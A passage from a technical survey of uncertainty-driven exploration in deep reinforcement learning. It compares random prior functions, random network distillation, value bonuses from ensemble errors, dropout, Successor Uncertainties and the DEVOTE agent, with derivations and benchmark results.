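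The evidence from reinforcement learning itself is less clear. Luis and colleagues used a pendulum task in which the pendulum hangs down at the start of each episode, and the agent is rewarded only near the upright position and penalised whenever it uses the motor. Larger ensembles usually did better but sometimes did worse, they suspect because most members had agreed on values close to zero. To guard against this, they had doubled the spread of the starting weights in their models of the environment and penalised negative outputs from the network that predicts uncertainty. Without the penalty, that network tended to collapse when rewards were sparse, but usually not when they were dense. Collapse is not certain, though, since an agent that averaged its ensemble and ignored the disagreement also did well on the pendulum.

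### Random prior functions

Osband and colleagues' remedy is to give each head a second network, the prior function, which has random weights and never trains. The head's estimate is the sum of the two networks' outputs. In the example with two rooms, this might give:

| | Familiar room: prior | Familiar room: trained network | Familiar room: sum | New room: prior | New room: trained network | New room: sum |
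|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Head 2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Head 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The trained network learns to cancel the prior in the familiar room. It has no data to make it do so in the new room, so the heads still disagree there. Heads 1 and 3 predict a value for the new room that exceeds the 0.05 penalty for entering, so the agent goes in as soon as it follows one of them. After enough visits, the sums for that room also approach zero, and the heads disagree only about places further on.

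The rest of the method is bootstrapped DQN. With a prior function pₖ and a trainable network fₖ, the action value of head k is

Qₖ = fₖ + βpₖ

where β sets the scale of the prior. Each head uses this sum both for its estimate and for its temporal-difference target, and training changes only fₖ.

#### Why this gives exact samples in a linear model

For a single linear regression with Gaussian noise, adding a random prior gives exact samples from the posterior, as in randomised least-squares value iteration. Let the observations be y = xᵀθ plus noise of variance v, and let the prior for the weights θ be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance λ for each weight. If the rows of the matrix X are the inputs, Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with

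mean A⁻¹Xᵀy / v and covariance A⁻¹, where A = XᵀX / v + I / λ

To draw a sample, add fresh noise of variance v to every observation, which gives ỹ, and draw weights θ̃ from the prior. Then keep θ̃ fixed and fit a correction w by minimising

Σ (ỹᵢ − xᵢᵀ(θ̃ + w))² + (v/λ) ‖w‖²

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the sum θ = θ̃ + w is

θ = A⁻¹ (Xᵀỹ / v + θ̃ / λ)

This is a linear combination of normal variables, so it is normal too. On average ỹ equals y and θ̃ equals zero, so the mean of θ is the posterior mean. The covariance of the bracket is XᵀX/v + I/λ, which is A. The covariance of θ is therefore A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, as in the posterior.

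For a single action with v = λ = 1 and nine rewards of zero, A is 10 and the posterior variance is 0.1. The noise added to the nine rewards contributes 0.09 of this variance, and the prior draw contributes 0.01. For an action the agent has never tried, there are no rewards to add noise to, so all the variance comes from the prior draw.

The deep version differs from the linear one in several ways, one of which is that it resamples the data instead of adding noise, so before the first reward the prior is its only lasting source of disagreement. Osband and colleagues present the linear result as a sanity check, not a guarantee for deep networks. Dropout and several other popular measures of uncertainty fail this check.

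#### Tests on tasks with sparse rewards

Their main test was the deep sea problem with a chest that always holds treasure. They used grid sizes N from 5 to 60, gave each agent 20 heads, and averaged five runs of up to 500,000 episodes. They compared bootstrapped DQN without a prior, with a penalty that pulls each head's weights towards their random starting values, and with additive prior functions. All three versions learned much faster than epsilon-greedy, but only the one with additive priors kept working as the grid grew. Its learning time rose roughly in proportion to N³.

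In a linear model, the weight penalty also gives exact posterior samples, but in the deep network it made little or no difference at any strength. Osband and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A network has far more weights than outputs, so constraining the weights may have little effect on the values. The starting weights also have to suit training, which limits their use as a prior.

The appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a comparison that counts against the dense/sparse rule. A DQN agent received a reward bonus of β/√n, where n was the true number of visits to the state. True counts are an ideal measure of novelty, but no agent has them in a large environment. The agent still learned much more slowly than the one with prior functions, whatever the value of β. Osband and colleagues suggest that such bonuses carry uncertainty back over many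 steps inefficiently, as expected from the overcounting of standard deviations on long paths.

The second task was to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. The pole starts hanging down, moving the cart incurs a penalty of 0.1, and the agent receives a reward only while the pole is upright, nearly still and close to the centre. The agent with prior functions learned the task. DQN, bootstrapped DQN without priors and D4PG, a strong method for continuous control, never reached a positive return. In Montezuma's Revenge, with three runs per setting, the prior changed the agent's behaviour qualitatively and could determine whether exploration succeeded.

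### Novelty as uncertainty about zero

RND performs almost the same calculation, as Burda and colleagues point out. If every target is zero, a head with the prior p trains its network f to minimise

Σ (f(x) + p(x))²

so f learns to copy −p. RND's predictor learns to copy a fixed random network, which is the same problem apart from the sign. The remainder after training, f + p, is the head's estimate in one method and the prediction error in the other. An RND network with three outputs could therefore have errors of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 in the new room. The mean of their squares is 0.087, while the variance of the three heads' estimates is 0.082. The two numbers differ only because the three estimates don't average exactly zero. RND's error thus measures uncertainty about a function that has been zero wherever the agent has looked.

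Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, turn this into a theorem about infinitely wide networks. In that limit, a network that starts as f₀ and trains on inputs X with labels Y ends up as

f(x) = f₀(x) + w(x) [Y − f₀(X)]

where the weights w(x) depend on the inputs and the architecture, but not on the random start. The labels shift all members of an ensemble equally, so the members differ only in the term

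f₀(x) − w(x) f₀(X)

RND's predictor starts as u₀ and trains on the outputs of its target g, so its error is

u(x) − g(x) = [u₀(x) − w(x) u₀(X)] − [g(x) − w(x) g(X)]

If all the networks have the same architecture and distribution of starting weights, the two brackets are independent draws of the term in which the ensemble members differ. Both have a mean of zero, so the expected squared error is twice the variance of the ensemble.

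Because the labels Y do not appear in this result, an ensemble of very wide networks trained on the same data would disagree about the new room by the same amount whether past rewards were zero or large. Zero rewards alone therefore cannot explain the collapse, at least in ordinary regression. The theory leaves out feature learning, the way practical networks adapt their internal features to the labels. Zanger and colleagues call the behaviour of finite networks an open question. In their small test with ten training points, the gap between RND's errors and the ensemble's variance shrank as the networks got wider. They also construct a different target for RND that makes its errors exact samples from a Bayesian posterior in the same limit.

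For small environments, Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA The Explorer*, show the same overlap without neural networks. Their agent learns a second table of values, E, for a copy of the task in which every reward is zero. All entries start at 1, although the true values are 0, so whatever remains of the 1 represents what the agent has yet to learn. If the agent ignores future states, each try multiplies the entry by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate, and after n tries

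E(s, a) = (1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.1, the entry is about 0.35 after ten tries, and its base-0.9 logarithm is exactly 10, the number of tries. A value estimate for a task without rewards therefore encodes a visit count. If the agent takes future states into account, E falls more slowly for actions that can lead to many states. For an action with k possible end states, it takes about k tries to raise the count by one.

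Novelty methods can suffer from the same collapse. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes its bonus from the size of a trained network's outputs, which tend to be close to zero in states very different from those in its training data, so the most novel states would get almost no bonus. The remedy is again a random prior function, scaled so that an unfamiliar state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1.

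### Where the two measures part

The two measures have different effects once the agent finds rewards. Suppose the familiar room contains a reward of 1 per episode, and the agent has time for only one room. The three heads' estimates for the new room are still 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, all below 1, so an agent that relies on value uncertainty stops exploring. The new room is as novel as before, so a large enough novelty bonus can still lead the agent there. This wastes time if the room is empty. But if the room holds a reward of 10, the agent that relies on value uncertainty misses it, because its prior made such a large reward very unlikely.

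An agent can also use rewards to learn about places it has never visited. In the appendix to their paper, Osband and colleagues consider a bandit problem in which the average reward is a weighted sum of d features. An agent that learns the weights needs a number of trials roughly proportional to d. An agent that relies on visit counts needs on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ trials to come within ε of every point in the feature space, or about 10 billion trials with ten features and ε = 0.1. More generally, an agent may already know what to do in a state that looks new, and may need a different action in one that looks almost familiar.

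Value uncertainty and novelty can differ even before the first reward. RND's error concerns only the current observation, while a value also depends on what comes later. If a familiar corridor leads to an unknown room, RND's error in the corridor is small, although the value of walking down it is still uncertain. RND's second value function accounts for what comes later, but only after the agent has collected a bonus.

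### First-visit optimism

An agent has first-visit optimism if it assigns high values to actions it has never tried. If the values are stored in a table, a designer can achieve this by starting them all high. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, explain why this is difficult with neural networks. If rewards are never negative, the usual starting weights give values near the bottom of the possible range. Starting the network with high outputs doesn't solve the problem, because training on familiar actions may also lower the estimates for untried ones. They therefore leave the network as it is and add a bonus based on visit counts, both when the agent chooses an action and when it estimates the value of the next state.

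Wahab and colleagues obtain the bonus from random value functions instead of counts. Their method, Value Bonuses with Ensemble Errors (VBE), starts with k fixed random networks fᵢ, each of which assigns a number to every state and action. A second set of networks f̂ᵢ learns to predict these numbers, and the bonus is the largest error:

b(s, a) = max |f̂ᵢ(s, a) − fᵢ(s, a)|

The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + c b(s, a), where c scales the bonus b. An untried action usually has a large error from the start, which gives the agent first-visit optimism. Wahab and colleagues prove that, with a large enough c, the initial value of Q(s, a) + c b(s, a) for any given state and action exceeds any chosen level with high probability.

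#### Turning a random function into a value function

If the predictors simply copied the random networks, as in RND, each error would disappear once the agent knew that particular state and action. VBE instead treats each random network as the value function of an invented task. It works backwards to the rewards that this task must have:

rᵢ = fᵢ(s, a) − γ fᵢ(s′, a′)

The predictor then learns from these rewards by temporal differences, just as the main network learns from extrinsic rewards. To see that fᵢ is the correct answer, add up the discounted rewards along a path, writing f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on for the values of fᵢ at successive steps:

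(f₀ − γf₁) + γ(f₁ − γf₂) + γ²(f₂ − γf₃) + …

Every term except f₀ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Suppose γ = 0.9, the values along a three-step path are 5, 2 and 4, and the episode then ends. The rewards are 3.2, −1.6 and 4, and their discounted sum is 3.2 − 1.44 + 3.24 = 5, which equals the first value.

The predictor can therefore reach zero error, but only if the agent has data on what follows. Suppose the agent has reached the third state of a chain but never pressed button b there, and the error for that button is 1. If its current policy would press b, then with γ = 0.7 the error is 0.7 one step earlier and 0.49 two steps earlier, however much the predictor trains on those two steps. The bonus leads the agent towards the unknown button from a distance, which is deep exploration. RND's error for the two earlier steps would be close to zero after the same training.

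*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same invented reward to measure uncertainty. It proves that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions. This result is the counterpart of the theorem about RND, but it also accounts for uncertainty about later states.

They tested the measure on grid worlds in which the agent has to open a door of a given colour. The training data came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but always failed at certain ones. Before each episode, the agent could reject some of the tasks, so it did well if it knew which ones it could not judge. Nearly every starting position and task appeared in the data, so novelty at the start was of little use. On the largest grids, the average returns were:

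| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| DQN, rejecting tasks at random | 3.39 |
| RND | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior mechanism | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 with prior functions | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 with prior functions | 6.53 |
| Error of random value functions | 6.72 |

The agents learned from a fixed set of data, so this tests how well they recognised value uncertainty and not how well they explored.

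#### How VBE relates to prior functions

Random prior functions contain the same invented rewards in disguise. For a fixed policy, substituting Q = f + cp into the temporal-difference error and rearranging gives

[ r − c ( p(s, a) − γ p(s′, a′) ) ] + γ f(s′, a′) − f(s, a)

The trained network f therefore learns from the extrinsic reward minus c times VBE's invented reward. Its output approaches the true value minus cp, so adding the scaled prior cp back gives the true value. Until f converges, the remaining error acts as a bonus that is positive in some heads and negative in others.

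The two methods use this error differently. Bootstrapped DQN with priors follows one head per episode, while VBE learns the errors separately and always adds the largest one to its values. VBE's scale c affects only the choice of action, whereas in bootstrapped DQN a larger c also increases the variance of the training targets, by a factor of c². Wahab and colleagues suspect the higher variance makes learning harder.

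### Results for Value Bonuses with Ensemble Errors

Wahab and colleagues first removed all rewards from the deep sea problem and counted how many states each agent visited in 10,000 episodes. They included ACB, which also gives a reward bonus but bases it on the maximum over an ensemble. VBE visited every reachable state on all the grids, including the 1,275 states of the 50 × 50 grid, with only one random value function. Bootstrapped DQN with priors used 20 heads and covered the grids of size 30 and 35, but not the larger ones. On the 50 × 50 grid, ACB largely stopped finding new states early on, and RND found them very slowly. A version of VBE that copied the random networks directly visited more states than RND but fewer than the full method, so both first-visit optimism and the propagation of errors helped.

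With the rewards restored and three other small tasks added, VBE learned fastest and reached the best final performance in all four. RND and ACB failed to learn in Mountain Car, where a car earns a reward only at the top of a hill that it is too weak to climb directly. They did better in Puddle World, which gives frequent penalties on the way to the goal. This is the opposite of what the dense/sparse rule predicts. A bootstrapped DQN with a single head and one prior function was competitive with the full ensemble in three tasks but failed in the deep sea.

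VBE consistently did better than bootstrapped DQN in six Atari games, with three runs of 25 million steps each, but its results against RND and ACB were mixed. RND was slightly better in Pitfall!, ACB overtook VBE in Gravitar, and none of the agents did well in Private Eye. VBE's advantage over novelty methods in small environments therefore did not clearly extend to these games.

Even in the deep sea grid, the ranking depended on implementation details. The agents normally learned values for a greedy policy that ignores the bonus. When Wahab and colleagues used a policy that includes it, RND and ACB learned quickly and beat VBE. The researchers traced this to the bias term, a single number that the network adds to its output in every state. Training on bonuses kept raising this number, which also raised the values of untried actions, so the two methods gained first-visit optimism by accident.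 When the features left out the bias term, both methods again failed to cover the grid.

There is also no proof that VBE's bonus always converges to zero, although it did in Wahab and colleagues' experiments. Existing theorems about temporal-difference learning cover a fixed policy with a linear model or certain wide networks, but VBE's policy changes as the agent learns.

### Does an arbitrary prior do the exploring?

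A random network contains no knowledge of the task, so one could object that these agents are guided by random numbers the designer put in rather than by uncertainty about value. Wahab and colleagues found a case in which this objection is partly right. In River Swim, the agent can drift downstream to a small reward or swim upstream to a large one, and its position is a number between 0 and 1. The standard version puts the large reward at 1. Networks with the usual random starting weights often give higher values to larger inputs, so the agent favours the correct direction before it has learned anything. This made methods such as bootstrapped DQN look better than they were, so Wahab and colleagues reversed the scale to remove the advantage.

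In the deep sea, the meaning of the two buttons varies at random from cell to cell, so the chance of such a lucky guess, a random function that already favours the winning sequence, shrinks exponentially with N. Osband and colleagues explain that the prior doesn't need to describe a good policy. It only needs to make at least one head value each new state highly enough for the agent to return, even if returning incurs a penalty. Once the agent has explored a state, training cancels the prior there, so the incentive remains only in states that it hasn't explored.

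The scale of the prior does involve an assumption about the task, because it determines how large a penalty the agent will accept to reach an unknown place. In the example with two rooms, the highest estimate for the new room is 0.4, so the agent would not enter it under any head if entering carried a penalty of 0.5. Similarly, in the task with the pole on the cart, the agent stayed still and received no reward when the scale was too small, while the effect of a larger prior took longer to wear off. The weight β of a novelty bonus involves the same assumption, and RND's target network is just as arbitrary as a prior function. The objection therefore applies to both families and gives no reason to prefer novelty when rewards are sparse. Osband and colleagues note that a prior could encode real knowledge of a task, but they used only random networks and left open which priors suit deep reinforcement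 learning.

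## Why is value uncertainty hard to estimate in deep networks?

Random prior functions keep an ensemble's heads from converging on the same predictions too early in states the agent has never visited. This helps keep the uncertainty estimate above zero there, but a useful estimate should also shrink as data accumulate, pass back from later states to earlier ones, and reflect a lack of knowledge rather than randomness in the rewards. Several popular methods fail one of these requirements even in problems with one or two states, where the right answer is easy to calculate.

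### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed continuing to do this after training. Each selection gives a slightly different prediction, and they used the spread of these predictions to approximate the posterior. An agent could explore with a single network instead of an ensemble by keeping one random selection of units switched off throughout each episode.

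*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that this spread stays the same when every data point is duplicated. Training minimises the average error over the data and the random selections. Copying the whole dataset doesn't change that average, so the best weights don't change, and neither does the spread. With a thousand times as many independent observations, the standard deviation of a posterior would typically shrink by a factor of about 32.

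The paper's appendix works out a small case, a network that estimates the mean reward of one action by adding up the outputs of those of its d units that are switched on. If each unit stays on with probability p, the standard deviation of the prediction is

mean prediction × √( (1 − p) / (dp) )

The standard deviation does not depend on the number of observations. With ten units and p = ½, a mean prediction of 50 has a standard deviation of about 16, whether the agent has seen ten rewards or ten million. If every reward has been zero, the mean and standard deviation are both zero. The agent therefore stays uncertain about a high-reward action it has tried many times, but is certain about an action whose rewards have all been zero.

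Suppose an agent uses dropout for posterior sampling to choose between two levers, one slightly better than the other. It keeps pulling the worse lever at some minimum rate forever, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls. With a reasonable posterior, regret grows only logarithmically. On the deep sea problem, dropout failed on large grids even after Osband and colleagues tuned both the dropout rate and how often the agent resampled which units to drop. A later version learns the dropout rate from data, which improves the approximation but does not guarantee how fast the spread of its predictions shrinks.

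### Fitting the Bellman equation with independent distributions

Another approach is to let the network output a distribution over each action value and train it by variational inference, the method that VIME applies to its model of the environment. The trouble lies in the usual training loss. Let the target Y, the value of the next state plus the reward, have mean μ_Y and standard deviation σ_Y. The agent fits a distribution X, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, by minimising the expected squared difference. If X and Y are independent, this is

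E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

The best mean is correctly μ_Y, but the best σ is zero because any spread in X adds to the error.

Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 without a reward or discounting, and the agent believes that state 2 is worth 10 ± 3. State 1 must then also be worth 10 ± 3, but training gives 10 ± 0. The agent then has no incentive to explore toward state 2, no matter how uncertain it is about that state's value. This failure occurs even without a neural network, and even when the family of distributions includes the right answer and the inference is exact.

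Ensembles avoid this problem because each head learns from its own estimate for state 2, which preserves the heads' disagreement. Osband and colleagues point out that most variational methods for reinforcement learning, including NoisyNet, used the loss with independent draws. NoisyNet, which learns how much random noise to add to each weight, also failed on large deep sea grids after tuning.

### The spread of returns

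Distributional reinforcement learning replaces each action value with a distribution over the returns the agent might receive. The spread of that distribution is aleatoric, so it measures randomness in the returns rather than uncertainty about the action value. For example, suppose a coin has landed heads 50 times and tails 50 times. An agent's belief about the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.05, which would fall to 0.005 after 10,000 evenly split flips. A distributional method, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, instead learns that half of the results are 0 and half are 1, so its standard deviation approaches 0.5 and stays there.

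An agent that samples from the wrong distribution can lose reward indefinitely. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, another always gives 0.9, and the agent knows this. Correct posterior sampling always picks the second action. An agent that samples from the distribution of returns draws a 1 for the first action half the time and then picks that action, losing 0.4 on average. Its average loss is therefore 0.2 per step, and more data doesn't reduce it.

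Distributional agents have nevertheless scored well on Atari. Osband and colleagues suggest that this may be because training is more stable, or because predicting a whole distribution gives the network more to learn from. Neither explanation involves measuring what the agent doesn't know. D4PG, a distributional method, failed on their pole-balancing task.

### When beliefs about different states are independent

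The uncertainty Bellman equation carries variances back from later states, so it avoids the failure of independent variational inference. Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, proved that this is still not enough for posterior sampling. Their result concerns agents that draw a value for every state and action, then follow the greedy policy for an episode. It assumes that

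- the draws for different states and actions are independent,
- each draw is as likely to fall a given distance above its centre as below it, and
- all actions in the same state have the same centre.

The third condition is natural before the first reward, when the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. Under these conditions, the agent carries out any given sequence of L actions with probability at most 2^−L.

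By symmetry, a given action is as likely to have the highest draw in its state as the lowest. It can't have both, so the probability that it has the highest is at most one half. The agent needs L such results in a row, and the draws are independent, so the probability of getting them all is at most (1/2)^L.

In the sparse chain of twenty states, the agent therefore reaches the reward at most once in about a million episodes, no better than by pressing buttons at random. The size of the variances makes no difference. If the draws for the correct and wrong buttons have standard deviations of 10 and 1, both centred at zero, the correct button still has the higher draw only half the time. Keeping the same draw for a whole episode does not help either. Each hypothesis then lasts long enough but is not coherent, because it may assign a high value to reaching the seventh state and low values to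 every action there.

Posterior sampling doesn't need accurate variances either. If an agent multiplies all its sampled values by ten, their variances rise a hundredfold, but the same actions still have the highest values. Optimistic agents, however, act on the mean and spread directly, so they do need variances that propagate correctly, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. High initial values could also break the symmetry, but neural networks tend to lose them early in training.

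#### Successor Uncertainties

Janz and colleagues made the draws depend on each other by placing the uncertainty in the rewards. They assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features, φ(s, a)ᵀw, with the same weights w everywhere. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)ᵀw

where the successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted sum of all the features the agent expects to meet from there on. Temporal-difference learning estimates ψ, and Bayesian linear regression gives a posterior for w. The agent draws one w per episode, which fixes all its action values at once.

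An example is a chain of three states in which each state-action pair has its own feature and the agent has so far chosen both actions equally often. One draw gives the last correct action a reward of 0.8 and every other action a reward of zero. Without discounting, the correct actions in the third, second and first states then have values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the wrong actions have a value of zero. The greedy policy for this draw goes to the end of the chain.

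On such chains, the uncertainty Bellman equation and a DQN with a Bayesian last layer did no better than random exploration. Successor Uncertainties and bootstrapped DQN both solved long chains, but bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation to approach the performance of Successor Uncertainties. The Bayesian last layer had looked much better in earlier experiments because the same action was correct in every state. Janz and colleagues show that a single-unit network that ignores the state can solve a chain with this property in a median of one episode.

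They also trained the method on 49 Atari games for 200 million frames each:

| Agent | Median score (random play = 0%, human = 100%) | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 209% | 38 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 160% | 33 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 107% | 25 |
| DQN with epsilon-greedy | 100% | 24 |

Successor Uncertainties beat bootstrapped DQN in 36 of the games, which was a strong result in 2018, but its results on games with sparse rewards were mixed. The agent scored 1,422 in Venture, where bootstrapped DQN scored 213, but zero in Montezuma's Revenge and only 133 in Private Eye, where bootstrapped DQN scored 1,813. The method also treats the estimated transition probabilities as exact, so it can underestimate how much the agent has yet to learn.

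### DEVOTE

Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions avoids all of these failures in principle. Its heads converge as data accumulate, each head learns from its own targets, and a head's values for different states are consistent with one another. Such methods still perform unevenly in practice, however. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, September 2026) traces this to three further failures and combines a remedy for each in an agent called DEVOTE.

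#### Uncertainty that vanishes between clusters of data

Suppose an agent has data near x = 2 and near x = 8 but none in between. A prior function should make the ensemble's heads disagree at x = 5, but a typical small random network is almost a straight line over this range. When the trained network learns to cancel that line near the data, it also cancels it in between, which removes the disagreement. In a one-dimensional test with three clusters of points, both a plain ensemble and one with ordinary prior functions became confident between the clusters, where their predictions were wrong.

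DEVOTE uses a sum of random cosine waves instead:

p(x) = √(2/m) Σ cos(ωᵢᵀx + βᵢ)

where m is the number of waves, and ωᵢ and βᵢ are their random frequencies and phases. For large m, and with frequencies from the right normal distribution, the values of this function at two inputs have a correlation of

exp( −distance² / 2ℓ² )

The length scale ℓ thus determines how far from an observation uncertainty falls. If the agent has learned the function's exact value at one point, an ideal Bayesian update leaves 22% of the variance at a distance of ℓ/2, 63% at ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ. With ℓ = 1, data at x = 2 and x = 8 have hardly any effect at x = 5.

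Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this on eight standard regression data sets, withholding the middle third of one input's range. They measured how often a badly predicted point from the gap received a higher uncertainty than a familiar point, where guessing gives 50%. The cosine prior reached 84%, an ordinary prior 75% and a plain ensemble 73%. However, the plain ensemble was better at ranking errors by size, with an average correlation of 0.30 between its uncertainty and the error, compared with 0.18 for both kinds of prior. The cosine prior therefore helps an agent recognise unfamiliar inputs, but not judge how wrong its predictions are.

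#### A prior that leaks into the learning targets

A network with a fixed prior p added to its output effectively learns from the real reward minus VBE's invented one, p(s, a) − γ p(s′, a′). If p is 0.5 here and −0.3 at the next step, the result is about −0.8 even though the real reward is zero. In a single update, this can swamp a real reward of 0.01. Wahab and colleagues had suspected that this extra variance makes bootstrapped DQN harder to train. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the idea by separating the two signals. They write the action value for head k as

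Qₖ = m + (pₖ + cₖ) + eₖ

and train the parts separately:

1. The mean network m learns ordinary action values from the real reward, with no prior involved.
2. The corrector cₖ learns to output −pₖ on the agent's data. The remainder pₖ + cₖ is therefore close to zero where the agent has been, and usually not elsewhere.
3. The network eₖ learns the discounted sum of the remainders at later steps. Its target is γ(pₖ + cₖ + eₖ) at the next state and action.

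Ordinary training constrains only the total. If m is 5 too high and the other parts are together 5 too low, the total is correct and the error doesn't increase the loss. With three separate losses, each part has to be right on its own. In principle, with sufficiently flexible networks and fixed targets, minimising the three losses also minimises the ordinary loss.

In a test of this effect, a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart was frozen, only the value networks were trained, and their predictions were compared with actual returns. Ordinary training produced nearly the same uncertainty everywhere and slightly overestimated the values. Separate training reduced the uncertainty in frequently visited states and kept it high elsewhere, though its value estimates there were often wrong too. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, separate training gave better uncertainty estimates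 only for length scales of 2.5 or more. At short length scales, ordinary training badly overestimated the values.

For exploration, DEVOTE passes back the absolute value |pₖ + cₖ| instead of the signed sum. Suppose a path leads to two unknown places with remainders of 0.4 and −0.4. Their signed sum is 0, which would make the path look familiar, but their absolute values add up to 0.8. With DEVOTE's discount of 0.998, a remainder of 1 that is a hundred steps away still contributes 0.82.

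The absolute remainder is essentially RND's prediction error, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues note. The reward enters the targets of neither cₖ nor eₖ, so DEVOTE's "value uncertainty" measures novelty, which the agent carries back through time and weighs against its estimated values. Because the corrector's target contains no noise, the corrector can cancel the prior after a few visits, even where rewards are so random that their average takes hundreds of tries to learn. Wahab and colleagues chose to learn random value functions by temporal differences partly because they wanted the errors to fade on a similar timescale to the main value function, and they expected the errors of direct copying to fade too soon.

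#### Networks that stop adapting

Once the agent has explored a corridor, the bonus there disappears and the networks have to learn to send the agent somewhere else, so successful exploration keeps changing what they must learn. Neural networks often get worse at such relearning during training, a problem called loss of plasticity. One symptom is dormant neurons, units whose output has fallen almost to zero. Ghada Sokar and colleagues first described them in deep reinforcement learning in 2023, according to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026). The exact cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. *AltNet* (2025) sorts the remedies into methods that constrain or perturb the weights and methods that periodically reset some or all of the network.

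DEVOTE uses soft resets. Every 250,000 steps, it moves each weight in the networks eₖ and the exploration policy halfway towards a new random value, so a weight of 1.2 with a new random value of −0.2 becomes 0.5. It doesn't reset m, so the agent keeps what it has learned about the task.

The clearest demonstration was in a U-shaped maze without rewards. After 250,000 steps, the agents with and without resets had both explored the area around the start. By 500,000 steps, the agent with resets had moved into the other corridor, while the agent without resets was still stuck near the start, although much of the maze was unexplored. Across five runs per setting, stronger resets led to more exploration and fewer dormant neurons. But with moderate resets, the agent still explored too little even though it had almost no dormant neurons, so dormancy can't be the whole explanation.

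Resets don't fix every kind of instability, either. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on three control tasks with added noise. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with observation noise. But in the most difficult settings, unstable temporal-difference learning did more harm than gradual plasticity loss.

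#### Results on five environments

The complete agent has two policies. One maximises m, while the other collects all the data and maximises

m/S + average over k of ( |pₖ + cₖ| + eₖ )

plus a small incentive to keep its actions random. S rescales the task's values to make them comparable with the bonus. Because the agent adds the whole average instead of following one head, it is optimistic and escapes the theorem about independent draws.

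Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared it with four agents built on the same version of SAC. One was SAC itself, which explores only by randomising its actions, and one added RND. The third, which they call Thompson sampling, followed one member of an ensemble with ordinary prior functions per episode. SOMBRL, the fourth, rewards itself for uncertainty in a learned model of the environment. Three of the five environments had no rewards, and the measure was how much of the environment each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

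| Agent | Deep sea, 50 × 50 | Spiral maze | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | poor | poor | poor |
| RND | better than SAC | failed | better than SAC |
| Thompson sampling | little benefit | good | little benefit |
| SOMBRL | better than SAC | better than SAC | better than SAC |
| DEVOTE | level with the best other agent | best | best |

Thompson sampling's weak result in the deep sea, despite its earlier success there, may be due to limited training. The agents had only 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes, and in Wahab and colleagues' tests bootstrapped DQN with priors didn't cover a grid of this size in 10,000 episodes either.

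In the other two environments, frequent rewards taught a useful skill but did not lead the agent all the way to the goal. AntMaze rewards a four-legged robot for moving towards a goal behind a wall, so the robot has to give up some of that reward to walk around the wall. PickAndPlace rewards a robot arm for lifting a cube, but this reward does not indicate where to put it. Both tasks give a large reward for reaching the goal. DEVOTE earned the highest return in both and reached the goals earlier than the other agents. RND was the only other agent to solve AntMaze, but in PickAndPlace it moved the cube to fewer places than plain SAC did.

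Removing one component at a time showed that each component's importance depends on the environment. Separate training helped in all three environments without rewards. In the spiral maze, where the unexplored area keeps moving, resets mattered most. In Cheetah, whose state is 17 numbers, the cosine prior and the way the agent passes uncertainty back mattered more. The choice of prior made little difference in the deep sea because the input has a separate entry for each cell, so almost any random function distinguishes the cells.

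The main reservation about these results is that Diaz-Bone and colleagues tuned the length scale separately for each environment, choosing from four candidates after trial runs that measured exploration. The best value was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 for Cheetah, and the choice strongly affected how much the agent explored in both. Some of DEVOTE's lead may therefore come from tuning, and someone with a new task would have to repeat the trial runs.

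All the inputs were states, such as positions and joint angles, not images. The cosine prior assumes that nearby inputs are similar. This is reasonable for positions but doubtful for pixels, because two screens can differ in many places and still show the same situation. There is also no guarantee that the uncertainty is accurate or that the agent explores efficiently.

### What ensembles cost

An ensemble of K separate networks needs about K times the memory and computation of one. How large K must be depends on how the ensemble is used. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks, the variance estimated from M + 1 independent value functions follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom. The estimate's typical relative error is therefore √(2/M), or 45% for an ensemble of 11 and 14% for one of 101. Posterior sampling can work with a smaller ensemble, because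 it needs only one member that assigns a high enough value to unfamiliar states and actions. In the deep sea tests of random prior functions, larger ensembles did better, but the benefit levelled off fairly early.

Sharing layers saves most of the computation. In the same wide limit, the average squared error of M heads in a single random-value-function model has exactly the same distribution as that ensemble variance. This helps explain how one such model could match an ensemble of 35 in the grid-world tests. Zanger and colleagues consider better learned features a promising addition for the hardest exploration problems.

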